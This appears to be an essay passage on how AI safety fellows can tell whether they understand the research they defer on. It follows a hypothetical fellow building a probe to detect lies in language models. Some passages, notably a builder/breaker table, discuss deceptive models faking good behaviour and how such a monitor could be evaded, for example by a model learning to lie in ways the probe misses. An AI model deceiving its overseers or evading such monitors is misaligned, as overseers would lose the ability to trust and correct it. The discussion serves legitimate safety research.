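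Meyers and colleagues also had some people copy a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Those people's ratings fell too, by about half as much as the ratings of people who gave explanations. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from being asked the same question twice, which may make people think harder or suspect that their first answer was too generous.

In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson found that the drop in ratings partly lasted for a week and extended to devices people had not seen before. She also raises the possibility of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to average the next time. This could explain why very high ratings fell, but very low ratings should then have risen, so it would not by itself lower the group's average.

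Ines therefore can't rely on a sudden feeling of ignorance to locate the problem. If she tries to explain why her probe should catch a deceptive model and ends up less confident, she might have felt much the same after explaining how a zip works. She would learn more by looking for the sentence where her explanation stopped making sense.

Ines's conviction may not weaken even if she discovers that she can't explain her 30%. An earlier study had reported that people became less politically extreme after trying to explain how complex policies would work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three failed attempts to repeat this result, with 1,054 people in total.

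### What people can notice in themselves

In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen lists several signs that a person may be deferring. He calls them "certainly not proof", and all have innocent explanations.

The first sign is that an idea comes to mind attached to a person. When Ines thinks about the idea that models might fake good behaviour, she thinks of Hubinger before any reason to believe it. But people who are careful about giving credit do this too, and a physicist may think of Einstein whenever she uses relativity. People who have forgotten where they got an idea won't notice this sign, although they are in a worse position than Ines.

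A claim may also seem obvious, or like something everyone knows. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the person may have absorbed a roughly true textbook summary that leaves out important details, or picked up a judgement from how other people act. Nobody on the fellowship ever argued to Ines that detecting lies was important, but they worked as if it was. But experts also find many things obvious because they checked them years ago.

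The most useful sign is probably the lack of a second layer of argument, because it is closest to what shallow deference means. Ines believes that a model's lies should be visible inside it, because the model has to keep track of the truth. When she asks herself how anyone knows that, she has no answer. Benson-Tilsen also suggests she look for a specific doubt about the evidence, an observation that would change her mind, and an idea of how things would look if she were wrong. Someone who finds none of these may still have worked the question out once and remembered only the conclusion, in which case she is deferring to her past self. Someone who has memorised two layers of argument will not notice a gap in her understanding until she needs a third.

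Fear is harder to interpret. A person who is deferring may feel nervous about saying the opposite because someone might get angry or she might later look stupid. Ines can test this by imagining telling the other fellows at dinner that interpretability is a waste of time. If the thought makes her uncomfortable, she has learned that disagreeing would be risky, perhaps because her mentor may one day write her a reference. That would be true even if she had excellent reasons for her view. And a fellow in a group that enjoys arguments could borrow all her opinions without ever feeling afraid.

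The last sign is a slight condescension towards people who haven't heard what informed people think. Benson-Tilsen adds that the person feels safe, because she knows the community values her work and is unlikely to abandon it for a newcomer's idea. When Ines's former colleague asked why people couldn't just switch off a dangerous AI, she smiled and said researchers had thought about that. They had, but she couldn't have told him what they concluded. But an expert who has answered the question fifty times might have smiled the same way, and a modest person can defer on everything without feeling superior.

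Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* proposes a more active test: whether you could regenerate an idea if it were deleted from your mind. Suppose Ines forgot her mentor's warning that the probe may detect only that a model is following an instruction to lie. With some thought she could work it out again, because she would still know how she made her examples and that a classifier learns whatever separates the two groups. But if she forgot that her P(doom) was 30%, nothing else she knows would lead her back to that number.

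The test doesn't suit every kind of knowledge. Nobody could regenerate the result of an experiment without repeating it, and experts rightly rely on thousands of such results. People can also easily overestimate how well they would do, because an idea seems easier to think of once they know it. Buck Shlegeris describes a similar discovery, in which a person believes she understands the argument for something, then finds that the arguments she has wouldn't be enough to persuade her of it. This doesn't require her to imagine forgetting anything.

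### What a mentor can look for

A mentor can ask about the work, even though she can't see these feelings. When Alex Turner asked John Wentworth for the evidence behind *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP*, Wentworth also described patterns he finds revealing in conversations and papers. One is how people respond to a surprising result. He looks for a hypothesis about why it happened, with parts someone could check by looking inside the system.

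Wentworth also asks whether people become confused about other things when their hypothesis turns out to be wrong, as they should if it was part of a gears-level model. A bad sign is talking only about settings visible from outside, such as the amount of data or the size of the model. He thinks he probably notices other signs he can't yet describe.

A fellow may have no hypothesis because she hasn't had time to form one. One commenter noted that when a program crashes, an engineer with a deadline will often just make it retry, because finding the cause takes longer and the job is to deliver the project. A mentor can allow for this by asking what the fellow would investigate if she had another month. People can also invent a plausible hypothesis on the spot, so it helps to ask what would count against it.

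Another commenter, PoignardAzur, described a first experience of working with colleagues who were really trying to achieve their objectives. They weren't especially skilled, but they told each other about difficulties, anticipated problems and weighed their options. PoignardAzur's later colleagues were more competent but seemed only to pretend to pursue their goals. A mentor who judges fellows by skill could easily prefer the second group.

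One way to test whether a fellow knows the purpose of her work is to ask Shlegeris's question: how would the project help align powerful AI if it went as well as possible? His impression, from experience, is that the people who do the best AI safety work usually have a clear picture of how it would help.

Some good researchers would answer badly because it is too early for anyone to know. Shlegeris gave the example of Andrew Wiles, who noticed that someone else's result might lead to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem in number theory, and worked on the proof for seven years. Max Daniel replied that this plan would not have worked if Wiles had adopted it as an undergraduate, or had lived 50 years earlier, before mathematicians had developed the ideas he needed.

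A fellow's ability to explain how her work would help doesn't settle what she should do next. Daniel said that if a project depended on mathematical logic, he might tell a beginner to put it aside and work through a logic textbook, even if she had a complete account of how the project would help.

### Three questions for Ines

In the eleventh week, Ines's mentor sets aside half an hour to ask her three questions. Ines could answer them in very different ways.

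The mentor first asks why the probe unexpectedly did much worse on a new set of questions in the seventh week. A shallow answer would be, "It probably overfitted. I tried more data and a different layer, and a bigger model might help." This answer is reasonable, but it would fit almost any failed probe equally well.

In an informed answer, she would say, "I think it learned to detect surprising sentences. Most of the false answers in my first set were absurd, like saying that Paris is in Peru. If I'm right, it should miss lies that sound plausible and flag true statements that sound odd. I tried 20 of each. It missed 14 of the lies and flagged 11 of the true statements." Her explanation could still be wrong, but it gave her a prediction to test. It also means the nine in ten she was so pleased with may have had little to do with lying.

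The mentor then asks how the project would help if it went perfectly. Ines might say, "We could detect deception, which is one of the core problems in alignment." This is true, but she could have taken it from the project's description.

Or she might say, "A company could run the probe while a model was working and stop the model when the probe went off. That's only an alarm, because it wouldn't give the model better goals. It also depends on the company taking the alarm seriously, and I'm relying on you for that, because I don't know how companies make those decisions." Here she defers on one step and says which one.

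For the third question, the mentor sets aside her earlier claim to Ines that a model must keep track of the truth to lie consistently. She asks what would happen to the project if a capable model could mislead people without keeping track of the truth, perhaps because training had led it to believe its own convenient reports.

Ines might say, "Then we'd need a more sensitive probe." She has learned to respond to a bad result with a better probe, but that would not help if there were nothing to detect.

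In the informed answer, the researcher explains which results would still hold and which wouldn't: "Improving the probe would be pointless for a model like that. My results on instructed lies would still stand, because the model I tested knew the right answer and I told it to say something else. But we couldn't learn anything from them about the models you're worried about. I'd stop working on the classifier and compare what a model says it did with a log of what it actually did. But first I'd want to know how much of the truth it loses, because it might be wrong about why it deleted a file and still know that it deleted it."

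### When good and bad answers mislead

Articulate people can prepare for the first two questions, which any visitor might ask. The third is harder to rehearse because the mentor can choose which assumption to remove. But fellows talk to each other, and some in the next cohort will have practised a few likely versions. A quick thinker may also improvise a sensible answer about a project she has hardly considered.

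Anxious people can understand the work and still give a shallow answer when questioned in person. Ines might give the shallow answer about the sensitive probe, realise her mistake on the way home, and write down the informed one that night. Her mentor could let people answer in writing the next day, but that would also give someone who doesn't understand the work time to ask a chatbot.

Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose half the fellows on a programme are deferring shallowly. In person, 80% of them answer the third question badly, and so do 40% of the fellows who understand their projects, mostly because of nerves. With a night to think, these figures fall to 40% and 10%. The table gives the chance that a fellow is deferring shallowly after her mentor has heard or read her answer:

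| How the mentor asks | After a bad answer | After a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 67% | 25% |
| In writing, overnight | 80% | 40% |

If a fellow has extra time to answer, a bad answer is stronger evidence of deference, but a good answer is weaker evidence against it. Even in the best case, the mentor would be wrong about one in five of the fellows she judged to be deferring.

Experts can also fail these questions because they often have sound judgements that they can't put into words. Ines's mentor can look at a graph of a training run and tell that something is wrong before she knows what it is. If Ines asked her to explain, she might do no better than Ines did on the first question. A fairer test would be to have her predict the results of some experiments. Someone guessing between two equally likely outcomes gets at least eight out of ten right only about 5% of the time, so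 even a short record of predictions is some evidence about her judgement. It is weaker evidence about how she would judge a very different kind of model, where her experience may not apply.

The numbers in the table are invented because Benson-Tilsen, Wentworth and Shlegeris don't give real ones. They drew their signs and questions from experience, and none reports checking the signs against a separate measure of what alignment researchers understand. The psychological experiments were narrower and mostly measured how students and online volunteers rated themselves on unfamiliar or everyday subjects. A fellowship could test the third question by asking all its fellows and then seeing who changed their plans sensibly the next time an assumption failed.

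## Remedies and the evidence for them

Ines was relying on other people for some of the steps, no matter how she answered her mentor's questions. She can say so openly or learn enough to judge those steps herself. Alignment researchers have suggested ways to do both, and ways for fellowships to help, but have seldom tested them.

### Deferring in the open

Admitting to deference takes almost no time. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that a person who feels strongly about something she hasn't investigated should say so and decline to argue for her view. She can then speculate aloud about what the reasons for it might be. If those reasons turn out to be weak, she need not change her mind immediately, because she never claimed to hold the view because of them.

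This can look evasive to people who think that anyone who makes a claim should defend it or drop it. Someone who is deferring can't honestly defend the claim herself, so she may start inventing arguments. Benson-Tilsen would let her refer the challenger to the person she trusts. Ines could say that she hasn't studied whether models will hide their aims, that Hubinger's account makes sense to her, and that anyone who wants to change her mind should show where his account goes wrong. Benson-Tilsen would apply the rule about defending or dropping claims more strictly to leaders than to their followers, though he sees that this is awkward for people who never asked to be followed.

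Naming the source also helps the listener. If the five fellows who told Ines about 2030 had each named the report they had read, she would have stopped at 25%. This is why Clarke wanted people to say whose timelines they were using. A listener who knows the report may also be able to say its analysis is wrong.

Benson-Tilsen also wants people to separate what they are adding from what they are passing on. Someone who prefers one vaccine to another might pass on that a chatbot and a web search favoured it, and add, as her only new evidence, that she has had both vaccines and got fewer side effects from the one she prefers.

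Someone who defers to an expert is harder to reason with because she can't follow the technical arguments, but she can still say what would make her stop trusting the expert. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, a question on which he would have to rely on an expert in genetics and virology. Arguing with him about the genetics would take a lot of work, but he would listen to someone who showed that the expert had made visible mistakes, had often put forward plausible arguments that later failed, or had fake credentials.

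Sometimes a person can avoid deferring by arguing from a weaker claim. To defend her project, Ines can point out that companies already let AI agents work for hours without a person checking each step. She knows this from having used such agents, and her argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

These tools would make borrowed opinions easier to trace, even if the people who hold them learn nothing. But saying "I'm deferring to my mentor on that" could become as automatic as saying that alignment is hard. Benson-Tilsen says he uses the tools only a bit himself. He also recalls trying to show newcomers at workshops that they were picking up a consensus to defer to, and why that mattered, but says he never really figured out how.

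### Starting from a blank page

Shlegeris's "sorry" placeholders are useful to someone who can already write out her argument. Many newcomers don't know whether they can. To find out, Neel Nanda suggests opening an empty document, setting a timer, and spending a full hour writing the case for AI safety being the most important problem to work on. A writer who runs out of things to say goes back to whatever seems confusing or doubtful, adds every counterargument she can think of, and starts again. The researcher who spoke to 75 fellows recommends doing a similar exercise without looking anything up, because where a person gets stuck, she has probably taken an assumption from other people.

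Nanda later suggested a way to organise the argument. The writer starts with a broad claim, such as that it is valuable to work on reducing the risk of extinction from AGI, and divides it into smaller ones:

- AGI will probably arrive within 50 years.
- By default, it will probably want things that would lead to catastrophe.
- If it does, it will probably succeed.
- People can do something today that makes this less likely.

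She then divides each of these in the same way until she reaches claims she can only take on trust. Nanda advises her to understand an argument before judging it, even if that means temporarily granting an assumption she doubts. People who try to do both at once tend to accept what sounds familiar and dismiss what sounds strange.

Another alignment researcher thought that the number of layers a person can add is a good measure of how much they have worked out, but doubted that adding layers is a good way for a beginner to learn. A beginner's first way of dividing up the problem will probably be bad, and experienced researchers divide it differently from each other. Nanda's four claims, for instance, leave out catastrophes that people cause by misusing an obedient AI.

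A quicker test is to look for disagreements with a partner. On the first day of John Wentworth's training at MATS, participants paired up and had about ten minutes to find something about alignment on which they disagreed, then changed partners and had to find a new disagreement. One participant reports in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* that he mostly had no views of his own from which to disagree. A single question can have the same effect. *Advice I found helpful in 2022* describes a retreat where Oliver Habryka asked the writer how AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. The writer gave a weak answer, which motivated them to improve it.

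### Learning to predict someone else

Newcomers can learn a lot by asking researchers about their work, but they may come away with only the conclusions. Nanda guards against this mainly by paraphrasing. He asks a researcher why, concretely, their work would reduce the risk from AI, then repeats the answer in his own words and asks what he got wrong or left out, until the researcher accepts the summary. This makes the researcher's part easier, because most people find it easier to correct a mistaken summary than to explain something well from scratch. It also helps Nanda notice where he is lost, because he finds it awkward to say something confused aloud. People who find this hard in conversation can send a written summary afterwards.

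He also asks what would make the researcher work on something else. Some people choose their topic because they think it matters most, and others because they enjoy it or are good at it. A newcomer who mistakes the second kind of reason for the first may conclude that an expert has judged the topic the most important.

Predicting what a researcher would say about a new question is a harder test than writing a summary. A busy researcher may accept a poor summary out of politeness, and a fellow with a good memory can write a good one without understanding it. The researcher who spoke to the 75 fellows suggests choosing someone who has published a lot, reading their work closely for perhaps five hours a week, and keeping a list of open questions. The fellow should be able to predict the person's answers and explain the reasons for them.

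Many people already do something like this with their friends and parents. *Shoulder Advisors 101* describes how people "hear" someone they know well commenting on what they are about to do. Wentworth spent two days of the summer 2022 MATS programme on an exercise called "train a shoulder John", which was meant to help participants imagine his comments in the same way. He spent a third day on the same exercise with Yudkowsky.

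One alignment researcher worried about this exercise because his impression was that the field had probably suffered from too many people acquiring a "shoulder Yudkowsky" that pushed them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. Wentworth replied that he had chosen the idea of an adviser to keep his views separate from the participants' own. More than once, when he disagreed with a participant, they told him their "John model" had predicted it, which implied that they had kept their own opinion. He admitted this wasn't quite direct evidence. The exercise also took a lot of his time, and he didn't think most groups should copy it.

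### Proposing schemes and breaking them

Predicting a mentor's objections won't help a fellow if the mentor has overlooked something. In another exercise, called builder/breaker by alignment researchers, one person proposes a way to make AI safe, others look for ways it could fail, and the first person tries to repair it. Wentworth's version, the Alignment Game Tree, continues by looking for flaws in the repairs and trying to fix those too. In *MATS Models*, he tells people to stop when the tree becomes unmanageable and look for problems that recur in different branches.

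In her last week, Ines tries this with another fellow for an hour. They assume that her probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers, and that a model lies in one answer out of 1,000.

| Ines proposes | The other fellow objects |
|---|---|
| Run the probe on every answer and stop the model when it flags a lie. | In 100,000 answers it would catch 90 of the 100 lies, but it would also flag 9,990 honest answers. Fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. |
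| Make it less sensitive, so that it flags only one honest answer in 1,000, even if it then catches only half the lies. | That gives about 150 alarms, 50 of them real, and people could check those. But the model gets away with half its lies. |
| Look at whole projects. A model that had to tell ten lies would get away with all of them only once in 1,024 times. | Only if each lie has a separate chance of escaping. If the probe misses lies that a model tells for its own purposes, it will miss all ten. |
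| Train the probe on lies of that kind. | Nobody has a list of them. |
| Start again. Whenever the probe flags a lie, retrain the model until the alarms stop. | The model may have stopped lying, or learned to lie in a way the probe misses. You would need another way of knowing when it lies. |

Under both schemes, Ines can't tell whether the probe works on the lies that matter unless she has another way of knowing when the model is lying. This gives her a reason to run the experiment she passed over in the tenth week, on a model that had learned to mislead people without being instructed to. Whoever trained that model would have a good idea of when it was misleading them. She would still be assuming that it resembled a far more capable model, and she has not examined whether such a model would lie at all.

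Wentworth calls problems that keep coming back "taut constraints" and thinks newcomers should face them directly. As evidence, he notes that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant reached essentially the same subproblem by very different routes, and that Christiano reached it within months of adopting builder/breaker. But the three knew each other's work, and their agreement is weaker evidence if they influenced each other.

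Benson-Tilsen recommends the same exercise in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. He tells beginners to break five proposals before doing much else, and to do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He prefers that they work on complete proposals, because someone who studies only part of one may not notice that its designer has moved the hard problem somewhere else. When a proposal fails, he wants them to guess a general rule, such as that no scheme can work unless it does a certain thing, and then try to refute it.

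Benson-Tilsen also warns against imitating doubt. Newcomers told to question assumptions often ask what alignment even is, or what an AI is supposed to be aligned to. He thinks these are important questions without satisfactory answers, but people often choose them because they are the easiest assumptions to question, and so avoid hearing what a more experienced person is trying to tell them. If Ines had answered her mentor's question about models that lose track of the truth by asking what truth is, she would have sounded independent but learned nothing about her probe.

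The exercise is difficult for people who know few proposals. The participant in Wentworth's session found that it required knowing proposals and their weaknesses from memory, and suggested looking them up during the session. When about 15 people once built a single tree in a shared document, many complained that it was unmanageable.

Wentworth thought the programme as a whole had worked well. He guessed that newcomers usually take about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful, and that his training had saved the median participant about three of those years. He based this on how good their project ideas seemed to him, and called it "very tentative and subjective". The estimate also depends on what he counts as a bad idea. The most common one, he thought, was to train an AI to help align AI, which he guessed about 75% of newcomers from machine learning suggested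 first. One reader replied that this was a whole research topic presented as a solution, not a bad idea. Jan Leike's main plan is now a version of it, so he might not agree that learning to reject it puts someone three years ahead.

Wentworth also wrote that he had no idea how often people should repeat his exercises or whether they teach lasting skills. He knew only that people reported getting a lot out of doing them once.

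### What classroom experiments add

Education researchers have much better evidence about a related technique, self-explanation, in which students explain material to themselves as they learn it. *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications* describes the experiment by Chi and colleagues that established the method. They tested 24 eighth-grade students on the human circulatory system. Fourteen then read a passage of 101 sentences and explained each sentence after reading it. The others read the passage twice, and their scores improved less.

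Bisra and colleagues later combined 69 such results. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists the effects, which are differences between group averages measured in standard deviations. The average was a little over half a standard deviation, so a typical student who had prompts to explain did better than about 71% of those who had none. The benefit depended on what students were doing and what the prompts asked for:

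| Task or type of prompt | Studies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Studying a text | 14 | 0.79 |
| Solving problems | 20 | 0.48 |
| Prompts to conceptualise | 13 | 0.87 |
| Prompts to explain | 12 | 0.68 |
| Prompts to justify | 20 | 0.42 |
| Metacognitive prompts, about one's own learning | 3 | 0.19 |

The last effect is not statistically significant, and three studies are too few to conclude much from. But the evidence gives a mentor some reason to ask a fellow how a probe could distinguish a lie from a surprising truth, and not just whether she feels she understands her project.

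*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found that prompting students to explain material to themselves produced small to moderate gains immediately after the exercise, but that the evidence from classrooms was less reliable. In several earlier studies, prompts had made no difference or had harmed learning. In the experiment in *Can prompts improve self-explaining an online video lecture?*, prompts greatly improved the quality of students' explanations, but students who had to explain more took longer. Some of the benefit in other studies could come from that extra time, though Chi and colleagues reduced this problem by having the comparison group read the passage twice.

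Explaining something to another person doesn't seem to be better than explaining it to oneself. In a laboratory experiment with 147 students, neither kind of written explanation helped. In a field experiment, 50 students tried every method, and explaining to themselves was the only kind of explanation that did more than the comparison tasks to help them apply what they had learned to new problems.

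These experiments are most relevant when Ines is trying to learn someone else's argument. If she reads Hubinger's account of why a model might fake good behaviour and stops after each step to explain why it follows, she is doing much what the students did with the passage about blood. She will probably understand and remember the argument better than if she just reads it twice.

The studies are weaker evidence on whether Ines should believe her own explanation. The students were learning settled science and mathematics, and the researchers marked their answers against a correct one. A student who explained the heart wrongly might have noticed her mistake when she read the next sentence. Ines could write a fluent but wrong explanation of how a model comes to deceive people, and might find nothing in her reading to correct it. She might even become more attached to it. The students also took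 their tests soon afterwards, while Ines would need to remember the reasons months later, when an assumption failed.

### The cost of having to think for oneself

Advice to form his own view of AI safety nearly led Nanda to give up on the field. As a final-year undergraduate, he took the advice to mean that he had to work out for himself whether AI was really dangerous and which research would help, and do so before he graduated in case he chose the wrong job. He also thought it was shameful to work on something because clever people recommended it. Experts disagreed with each other, so the task seemed impossible, and the anxiety paralysed him.

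Nanda recovered by lowering the stakes. He took a year out and did three internships in AI safety, knowing he could still go into finance if they went badly. A researcher at OpenAI told him he too had started without clear views and had formed them gradually while he worked. Nanda now suggests spending perhaps 10% of one's working time (six working days in a twelve-week fellowship) on strategy and high-level questions in the long run, and more before a big decision.

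Other people have felt the same pressure. A student group organiser wrote that she had begun to feel like an impostor because she had no views of her own on the causes she favoured. Another researcher asked Nanda what share of the people who try to form their own views have problems like his. He guessed 40%, but he knew that the people who had told him about their problems were not a representative sample.

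The researcher who asked had formed his own views by shutting himself in his room for months to think about safety. He also read a lot and talked to other students. He doubted that doing research would naturally lead to views about the overall risk, because nobody can run experiments on AGI. Nanda found this interesting and said his own advice might not suit everyone.

The same researcher gave the best argument for accepting this drawback. In his example, Bob asks an expert, Alice, what to work on, and she says robustness, which means making AI systems behave well in unfamiliar conditions. She has a detailed idea of which kind of robustness would help and why, but Bob hears only the word. If he starts a robustness project alone, he has perhaps a 1% chance of making progress that matters. After thinking about the problem himself, he prefers another topic, where he has a 50% chance because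 he knows what a solution would need to do. Alice is more likely to be right about which topic is better, but robustness would have to be more than 50 times as valuable for Bob to do more good by following her advice. The numbers are only illustrative, and the argument doesn't apply if Alice is there to guide him.

People who choose their own projects therefore have the most to gain from understanding the arguments. Nanda thinks people can be excellent engineers, research assistants or operations staff without a full view of AI risk, by finding someone they trust and doing what that person thinks best. The other researcher largely agreed, but wanted even these people to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to a new question. He suggested asking whether they could describe an experiment in which an AI system seeks something like power or resources because these would help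 it reach its goal, in enough detail that a programmer could build it that day.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that working on the hardest problems usually means less money, fewer collaborators and slower progress, and he doesn't want people to feel bad about refusing. He would much rather they said the sacrifice was too great than took on related work and convinced themselves that it addressed the hard part.

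### Changing the fellowship

A fellow may need her programme's permission to spend six days questioning her project. The researcher who met the 75 fellows proposed that each fellow set a goal for reducing her confusion, alongside the usual goals for research and networking. By the end of the programme, she should be able to explain to a clever outsider, step by step, at least one way that AI could cause a catastrophe. He expected that directors had already noticed the problem and found it hard to solve. He accepted that people learn a great deal by doing research, and that a programme which produced 30 deeply confused people and no papers would be worse than the current ones.

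MATS had already begun teaching some of this. *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* mentions sessions on identifying threat models and on builder/breaker. But the results programmes publish are mostly about careers. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that, of the fellows they assessed, mentors judged that 77% could produce a paper for a leading conference within a year, 41% could get a job offer from a safety team, and 16% could found an organisation. A mentor could rate a fellow highly on all three without knowing whether she could explain the purpose of her work.

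Evidence about understanding comes mainly from the fellows themselves. Thomas Larsen, who trained under Wentworth in 2022, had been studying infra-Bayesianism because he liked mathematics, and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He says on the MATS website that the programme gave him a much deeper understanding of the problem and that he learned over three times as fast as he would have alone. Programmes should hope for this kind of change, but they choose which testimonials to publish, and nobody can observe how fast Larsen would have learned by himself.

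Mentors could also give less specific advice. Benson-Tilsen suggests trying this with very motivated fellows, much as a climbing coach might tell a climber to try a wider variety of moves instead of telling her where to put her foot. He also warns mentors against telling a fellow whose opinion to adopt on a key question, because this teaches her to adopt other people's opinions. He has mentored people this way with what he calls "unknown success". A beginner may need more specific guidance. When Ines's probe failed in the seventh week, advice to try more kinds of things would have encouraged what she was already doing, but asking what her false answers had in common might have led her to the fault.

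### Refine

The start-up Conjecture went further in 2022 with an incubator called Refine, which aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own rather than assign participants to a mentor's agenda. It looked for resourceful people whose ways of thinking were unusual in the field. Participants began with readings and exercises on how science makes progress, including the value of productive mistakes. In the middle of the programme, according to *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week*, the organisers pushed them to generate and revise ideas first and make them clear to others later.

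That November, in *What I Learned Running Refine*, the organiser judged that none of the first cohort's five participants had met the original aim. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly.

He was happier with other results. The participants wrote about 25 posts, and every participant said they would highly recommend the programme. Several alignment researchers told him that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, and such understanding is closer to a remedy for shallow deference than a new agenda would be. However, some participants had already been working on alignment, other researchers gave negative feedback, and there was no comparison group.

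He thought he had made three mistakes. He had advertised mainly to effective altruists and rationalists, so he was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. He had chosen people who each lacked at least one quality needed for independent research, such as the ability to tolerate its financial and emotional strain. And he had spent too much time discussing how to think about research, when he should have started with a tour of existing work and with finding holes in participants' models of alignment. Benson-Tilsen would probably disagree about the tour. He advises people to read some of Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing and little else, because researchers have not yet stated the field's problems well.

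Someone who later discussed Refine with its organiser thought his verdict was a bit harsh, because very few people would find a new direction even in a perfect programme, and Refine had been too short. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, a group of five would still produce none 59% of the time, so Refine's result is poor evidence against trying again.

The organiser decided not to, partly because he had come to doubt the aim. Training people to find new directions left them to work out what solving alignment would require. He had his own ideas about that question and went back to working on it.
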